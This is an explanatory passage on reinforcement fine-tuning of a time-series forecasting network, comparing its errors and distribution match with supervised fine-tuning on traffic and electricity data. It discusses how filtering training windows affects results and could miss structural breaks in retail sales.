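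Reinforcement fine-tuning had a mean squared error about 10% lower than the supervised methods across the eight datasets and all data sizes. To see whether it handled shift better, Li and colleagues compared the distribution of the forecasts with that of the actual later values using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In a harder test, they fine-tuned the network on one series and forecast a related one, such as data from another traffic sensor. Reinforcement fine-tuning reduced the divergence from 0.136 to 0.125 for traffic, from 0.141 to 0.120 for electricity transformers and from 0.165 to 0.103 for European electricity.

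The lower forecast errors on the new series are better evidence of improved adaptation to change than the closer match between distributions. A forecast can have the right distribution but place the peaks on the wrong days. The reinforcement score also directly rewards realistic fluctuation, which would bring the distributions closer even without any shift. For the other traffic sensor, the squared error was 9.18 without fine-tuning, 5.07 with supervised fine-tuning and 4.64 with reinforcement fine-tuning. With both methods, the network had therefore learned something useful beyond the level of the original series.

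Part of the advantage of reinforcement fine-tuning came from selecting the training windows. Li and colleagues removed noisy windows and those that the pretrained model already forecast well or forecast very badly. On European electricity with 20% of the data, the error of reinforcement fine-tuning rose from 4.20 to 5.95 without this selection, close to the supervised result of 6.47. With all the data, it rose only from 3.77 to 3.95, still far below the supervised result of 5.38.

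The same selection could be harmful after a structural break. It discards a window when the model's 90% range covers less than 70% of the actual values. It is therefore likely to discard the first weeks after a new competitor opens or a promotion loses its effect, although those weeks contain the most useful information about future sales. A retailer would need to exempt recent weeks from the filter, then use the weeks that follow to check whether fine-tuning on the exempted ones had helped.
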